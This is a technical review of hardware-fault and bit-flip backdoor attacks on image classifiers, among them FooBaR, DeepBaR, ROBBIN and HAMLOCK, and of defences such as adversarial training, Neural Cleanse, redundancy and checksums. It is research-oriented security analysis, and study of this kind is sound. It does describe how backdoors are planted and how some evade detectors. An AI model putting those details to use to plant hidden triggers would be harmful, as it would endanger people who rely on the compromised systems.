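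They ran the attack on a desktop computer with three commercial DDR4 memory modules, in which 7.1 to 60.9 per cent of pages were vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, success rates were close to 90 per cent or higher on all three. Attacking the eight-bit ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 bit flips, several times as many as ProFlip's attacks in software, but the chips could actually produce these flips.

Roy and colleagues also reran OneFlip on the same modules with the same kind of trigger. On VGG-16, its success rates were 77.3, 85.6 and 70.1 per cent, and the unwanted flips reduced accuracy from 93.34 per cent to 75.2, 52.5 and 66.7 per cent. These are a competitor's measurements, but the spread between modules supports the main argument that a result from one chip is of little use in predicting the result on another.

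ROBBIN also lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by about five points, more than in most of the software studies. On ImageNet, the attack reached 97.7 per cent success against an eight-bit ResNet-50, while the network's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 84.9 per cent. Other papers report about 76 per cent accuracy for this network, so Roy and colleagues may have counted something other than the top label.

Reloading the model removes ROBBIN's flips. DeepVenom (2024) flips bits during training instead, so the model the owner saves can already contain the backdoor.

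### A fault inside the network as the trigger

In the attack by Hommes and colleagues, the fault changes a single byte in one feature map to 127, the highest value a signed eight-bit number can hold. This change triggers the backdoor, so there is no δ to optimise.

They planted the backdoor in software in two ways. With access to training, they overwrote that byte in 10 per cent of the training pictures and relabelled those pictures as class 7. The network learned to associate the value with the class, much as a *FooBaR* network learns to associate silenced neurons with its target. Without access to training, they edited a trained network's weights by hand to build a path that carries a high value from the chosen byte to the target's logit. The second method lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by about two points, while the first barely lowered it.

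The table shows how often attempts at each kind of fault produced the intended value on real microcontrollers. One version changes a pixel while the chip copies the input picture, so the hardware introduces the one-pixel perturbation.

| Where the fault acts | Dataset | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input pixel | MNIST | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | MNIST | 20.2% | 99.9% |
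| Second convolutional layer | MNIST | 17.8% | 100% |
| Second layer, one instruction | MNIST | 13.0% | – |
| Second convolutional layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

Hommes and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100 per cent in every row, but they count only attempts in which the fault worked. The chance of getting the target label in a single attempt is therefore the figure in the table, which is about one in seventeen for electromagnetic pulses on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can keep trying may not mind the low rate. In the single-instruction test on MNIST, the first successful fault came after a median of six attempts. The rate matters much more if the device classifies a picture only once.

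The team also applied such faults to networks without a backdoor, and accuracy did not change. A single altered byte is therefore not enough to change the label unless someone has already put a backdoor in the network.

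## Defences and what they were tested against

A defence can make small changes to the input harmless, look for behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network, or detect faults in the hardware. Researchers have tested most defences only against the kind of attack each was designed for. The attacks in *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* don't belong to just one kind, because the attacker uses a hardware fault to plant the behaviour and then an altered picture to exploit it.

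### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked pictures. The owner of the network solves

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with each maximum taken over all ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's fixed-size problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the owner runs a few steps of PGD, the repeated sign-step attack, on every batch, then updates the weights using the resulting pictures and their correct labels. With K attack steps, each update requires K + 1 gradient computations instead of one.

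For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution, because the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁. The three-pixel classifier from the earlier examples gives its picture a score of 0.7. With ε = 0.25, the worst perturbation lowers the score to 0.7 − 0.875 = −0.175 and raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.78, and adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss.

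In the earlier example, the second coordinate of every picture is zero, so ordinary training cannot distinguish the classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂. With ε = 0.1, a picture with x₁ = 1 has a worst-case score of 0.9 under the first classifier and 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.1 under the second, so adversarial training removes the weight on x₂. If the second coordinate carried a little information about the label, removing its weight would also reduce accuracy on clean pictures. One would expect this trade-off from Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features.

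Against universal perturbations, the attacker has only one δ for all pictures:

minimise over θ: max (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The maximum loss under a universal perturbation cannot exceed the maximum under separate perturbations, because an attacker who can choose a different δ for each image can also choose the same δ every time. A network with a low worst-case loss for separate perturbations therefore has a low loss for universal ones of the same size, but not the other way round.

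A good universal perturbation can take many steps to compute, and repeating them for each weight update during training requires a lot of computation. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several ways to address this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained networks on precomputed perturbations, which helped only marginally. The survey attributes this to the networks learning to resist only those fixed perturbations. A later method computes shared perturbations during training, which takes about 20 times as much computation as normal training. Shafahi and colleagues update the shared perturbation δ and the weights together, which takes much less. An extension of their method keeps a separate δ for each class and resists universal attacks considerably better, because such attacks do not affect all classes equally.

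### Defences that only hid the gradient

PGD finds a perturbation within the allowed limit that produces a large loss, but not necessarily the largest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Defensive distillation, an early example, did this by saturating the softmax.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

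A defence that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying the picture shows how such an attack works. The toy picture (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.5), which scores 0.8. Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. The attacker can instead run the defence forwards but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which gives the usual (2, −1, 0.5). A sign step of 0.25 leads to (0.25, 0.55, 0.15), which rounds to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and scores −0.075. The label changes, so the rounding gave no real protection. For defences that add randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

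An attack built for a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Designing one takes skill and time, and a team testing its own defence has little incentive to do it well. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a strong minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robustly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest successful change. The fourth tries random changes using only the network's scores, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

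One of the PGD versions also replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences. In its untargeted form, this loss is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −1/2, so a defender cannot hide the gradient by scaling up the logits, as defensive distillation did.

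*RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, adopted AutoAttack because it had improved on almost all the original evaluations in a large study. Designers can overfit their defences to a fixed test, so outside researchers are also invited to submit results from adaptive attacks. AutoAttack can show that a defence fails, but a defence that passes may still fail against a stronger attack.

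### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between these models and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Accuracy cost |
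|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The most robust model in the first row is 93.6 per cent accurate on clean pictures and 75.28 per cent accurate under attack, so an attacker can change the label of about 18 per cent of all pictures from right to wrong. On ImageNet, the average model labels fewer than half the pictures correctly under attack, although the limit is half as large.

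These results come from several years of work in a slow-moving field. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison date from 2018 to 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, also used established models in its experiments, whose robust accuracies ranged from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is harder to measure than it appears from the table. Bunzel also reports the gap to the best ordinary classifier, which averages 12.01 points in the first row and 17.88 on ImageNet, but this gap also reflects differences in network design. Comparing each network with an ordinary one of the same design is more informative, although about half of these comparisons use a related network because no published figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss rises slightly on CIFAR-10, to 7.92 points, and falls on CIFAR-100, to 13.96. All the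 ImageNet matches are exact.

Robust accuracy also holds only for the norm and limit in the test, so *Auto-ART* tests each network under several norms.

Fooling images can lie far outside all these limits. Neither *FooBaR* nor *DeepBaR* includes an attack on a network with min-max training, so it is unknown whether such training would weaken a planted backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse turns the universal attack into a detector

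A detector for planted behaviour can examine the trained network instead of each input. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others introduced in 2019, looks for the trigger by carrying out an attack. For each class t, it solves

minimise over m and Δ: Σᵢ L(θ, (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ, t) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here Δ is a pattern, and the mask m determines how much of it replaces each pixel. The first term rewards a pattern that makes the classifier assign every picture to class t, and the second penalises a large mask. This is a search for a targeted universal perturbation, but it penalises the area of the change instead of using the bound ε.

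Such a pattern doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, because Weng and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations also work on benign networks. Neural Cleanse therefore checks whether any class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 12, 62, 65, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 70.5, and the median distance from it is 5. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of about 7.4. The smallest mask is 58.5 below the median, or about 7.9 units. The method flags any class more than 2 units below the median, so the first class looks like the target of a backdoor.

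This search suits backdoors with a small patch as the trigger. In *DeepBaR*, the attacker computes a new δ for each picture, so there is no patch for the search to recover. Breier and colleagues conclude that defences against triggers do not apply to their attack, and Martínez-Mejía and colleagues write that existing backdoor defences do not effectively protect against fault-based attacks. Neither team ran Neural Cleanse on an infected model.

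Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because one pattern might silence the faulted neurons on many pictures. In the example with two first-layer neurons, adding (−0.6, 0.2, 0.7) to a picture lowers the first neuron's input by 0.45 and the second's by 0.2. As long as no pixel leaves its valid range, the effect is the same for every picture, and doubling the pattern doubles it. The search could find such a pattern for the target class, but it would count as a backdoor only if its mask were much smaller than the masks for the other classes. Silencing a whole layer may well require changing most of the picture, in which case the target class's mask would not be unusually small.

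Other detectors look for triggered examples in a dataset. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, trace how much each input value contributes to the output through active ReLUs, then group examples with similar contributions. In their experiments on network traffic, the method worked when 1 per cent of the examples contained the trigger. Their threat model covers poisoned data and excludes direct changes to the weights. A *FooBaR* training set contains no fooling images, so the method would have no triggered examples to find there.

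### Using the fault attack as a test

Breier and colleagues propose that a network's owner use their attack to check the network for infection. The owner computes 12 images that silence an assumed set of neurons, as in the control experiment on benign networks, and checks how the network labels them. If a large share of the images receives the same label with high confidence, the owner treats the network as infected and retrains it. Computing the 12 images takes less than an hour on a laptop.

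Breier and colleagues suggest basing the cut-off on the lowest success rate among infected models, which was 60 per cent with at least 25 faulted neurons. A 60 per cent cut-off would also flag a benign network when the owner assumes 89 or 128 faulted neurons, because more than 60 per cent of the control images received the same label at those settings.

The owner would have to use confidence to tell these cases apart, but most of the published benign confidences are impossibly low for ten classes, so they cannot be used to set a cut-off. The test also gives only 12 labels for each network, and Breier and colleagues report no false-alarm or missed-infection rates.

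The owner must also guess which neurons the attacker chose, because images that silence the first 25 neurons may leave the attacker's 25 neurons active. Even in the small convolutional network with five filters, an attacker can choose one or more filters in 31 ways, and VGG-19 has 64 filters in its first layer alone.

The owner can test the effect of completely silencing a layer without fooling images, by setting the layer's outputs to zero inside the network and reading the resulting probabilities. This takes one partial run per layer and also works for deep layers. An infected network should favour the target class, but a benign network also favours some class when a layer is silent, so the owner would need similar clean networks for comparison. Neither fault paper reports this test, and the infected DenseNet-121 might be hard to spot because its confidence in the target class never exceeded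 0.1.

### Retraining on fooling images

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from a VGG-19 model by retraining it. The backdoor's target label was "great grey owl". They computed 1,000 fooling images from training photographs, then continued training the model on these and 34,745 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Afterwards, the model gave the target label to about 5.33 per cent of roughly 3,000 fooling images, compared with an average of 98.30 per cent for VGG-19 models faulted in a deep layer.

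*DeepBaR* claims in its introduction that this works for every architecture and dataset in the study, but reports a result only for this model. It also calls the procedure "adversarial training", which usually means the min-max method, where the owner computes a new attack against the current weights before each update. Here, the team computed the 1,000 images once, before retraining. The procedure is closer to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' retraining on precomputed universal perturbations, which gave little protection against new perturbations.

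The paper does not say whether the team recomputed the 3,000 test images for the retrained network. If the images were computed from the old weights, retraining of any kind could explain much of the drop, because it can make old fooling images ineffective. Retraining another copy on the 34,745 ordinary photographs alone would have shown how much the fooling images contributed.

The method could still plausibly weaken the backdoor itself. The faults trained the network to favour the target class, owl, when the faulted layer is inactive. Training on correctly labelled fooling images pairs the same inactive state, or nearly the same, with many different labels. The network can then reduce its loss by spreading probability over many classes, which removes the link between the inactive layer and the target class.

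Martínez-Mejía and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would repeat the search on the retrained weights, perhaps with more than 200 steps or an extra loss for the target class. They also do not report the retrained model's accuracy on clean photographs. The defence is limited in practice because the owner has to know or guess the faulted layer to compute the fooling images.

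### Repeating the computation

The owner can stop the backdoor from forming by detecting the faults during training. The simplest check is to compute everything twice and compare the results. A third computation allows a majority vote, so the program can continue with the correct value. Designers of encryption hardware have long used such methods.

Breier and colleagues argue that this requires too much computation for neural networks. Encrypting one block with GIFT, a small modern cipher, takes 29 to 41 clock cycles on an embedded processor, while a network like VGG-19 needs billions of operations for each image.

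The ReLU-skip affects only the activation functions, so a defence could repeat just the ReLUs and compare the results. VGG-19 has about 15 million ReLU outputs per picture, so this would add less than 0.1 per cent to the number of operations, though comparing values and moving them through memory also takes time. The attacker could respond by faulting the weighted sums, which this check does not cover.

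Rechecking a small random sample of ReLU outputs may be enough to detect training faults, because the attacks need so many faults. With 25 faulted neurons and 3,000 faulted pictures, *FooBaR* requires 75,000 skips in each pass through MNIST. If the owner rechecks one output in 10,000, and half the skips change nothing because the output was already zero, the owner would catch 3.75 faults per pass on average and miss all of them only about 2 per cent of the time. *DeepBaR*'s attack on a deep layer of VGG-19 requires far more skips, so it would be much easier to catch. Both estimates assume that the attacker cannot also disturb the checks. Neither paper tested this kind of defence.

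Repetition fails if the attacker causes the same error each time. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues cite an experiment in which precise equipment injected identical faults into two redundant circuits at once. Repetition also misses errors that were present before the computation began, because a flipped weight gives the same wrong result twice.

### Checking the program's path

A control-flow check verifies that the processor executed the program's steps in a permitted order. For example, the code for a ReLU could add 1 to a counter in the part that copies a positive value and 2 in the part that writes a zero. A correct run ends with the counter at 1 or 2. If a fault skips the jump between the two parts, both run and the counter ends at 3, which reveals the fault.

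The check adds a few instructions to each ReLU, which is a lot for such a short function but little compared with the weighted sum before it. It misses faults that leave the program on a permitted path. If the attacker corrupts the comparison so that a positive input looks negative, the counter still ends at 2, the expected value. Resetting the register that holds the output also leaves the path unchanged, and code that computes a ReLU without a jump has no branch to check.

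Sensors offer more general protection. They are separate circuits that detect the physical disturbance itself, such as a local change in voltage, but only if they are sensitive enough and close enough to the fault. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues mention sensors and control-flow protection as methods to borrow from cryptography, but they do not test either on a neural network.

### Checksums on stored weights

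Most hardware defences for neural networks protect the stored weights. A checksum reduces a block of weights to one number, such as their sum, which the owner compares with a trusted value. If an attacker flips one bit and changes a weight from 5 to 69, the sum rises by 64. Summing all 144 million parameters of VGG-19 takes less than 1 per cent of the operations needed to classify one picture, although the processor also has to read every weight from memory.

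A simple sum of the weights misses two flips that cancel, such as one that raises a weight by 64 and another that lowers a weight by 64. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible for an attacker to find changes that leave the result the same, but it takes more computation. The owner also has to repeat the check, because an attacker can flip bits after any check. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues list further methods, including error-detecting encodings, swapping data in memory, and decoy weights that lure the attacker into flipping bits the owner is watching.

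Breier and colleagues point out that a checksum can stop Targeted Bit Trojan, since the owner can reload the original model when the check fails. A checksum misses *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR*, because their backdoors are already in the trusted copy. The weights also change at every step during training, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with. A checksum also misses the attack by Hommes and colleagues, because the fault that triggers their backdoor changes an activation rather than a weight.

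### Backdoors completed by the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires changes to both the network and the chip it runs on. The attacker, a chip manufacturer who has the network's weights, alters up to three neurons so that a 3-by-3-pixel patch makes their outputs unusually high. The altered network alone still labels a picture containing the patch correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors one or more bits of each neuron's output. When the outputs cross a threshold, a second circuit adds a large value to the target class's logit, so the picture gets the wrong label.

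With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded on 100 per cent of triggered pictures in all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With three neurons in different layers, it succeeded on 93 to 100 per cent. Without the malicious circuits, the same networks gave the target label to at most 0.6 per cent of triggered pictures.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the altered networks. It searches for a pattern that changes the label, and in the software model the patch changes no labels. However, it also missed every network with DFBA, an ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so this test does not show that evading Neural Cleanse required moving part of the backdoor into the chip.

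Detectors that examine a network's internal behaviour on each picture give clearer evidence. Amgain and colleagues measured how well two of them separated triggered from clean pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK and between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA. The tests left out the malicious chip, so the network was not misclassifying anything.

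Two other detectors use only inputs and outputs, and the team also tested these with the malicious circuits active. Their scores for HAMLOCK were mostly close to 0.5, but they did little better on DFBA, where the highest score was 0.63. Only the detectors that examine internal behaviour catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, although Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports this of the tools in general.

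Retraining did not remove the attack either. The one-neuron version still succeeded every time, even when the defender retrained on correctly labelled pictures containing the real trigger. The software network already classified those pictures correctly, so there was no error that would make training change the altered neuron.

The evidence on detecting the circuits is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed them with commercial tools and estimated that they add at most 0.1 per cent to the chip's area and at most 0.05 per cent to its power use, except on the VGG-16 chip, where power use rises by 3.4 per cent. They argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide differences of this size, but they did not build a chip or try any hardware detection method.

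Repeating the computation on the same chip would not help, because the circuits respond to a triggered picture the same way each time. Running the software model on a trusted machine and comparing its labels with the chip's would reveal the attack, but only when a triggered picture arrives, and it would require a second full computation. Swarup Bhunia, one of the designers of HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would combine inspecting the finished chip with monitoring the network's internal behaviour while it runs.
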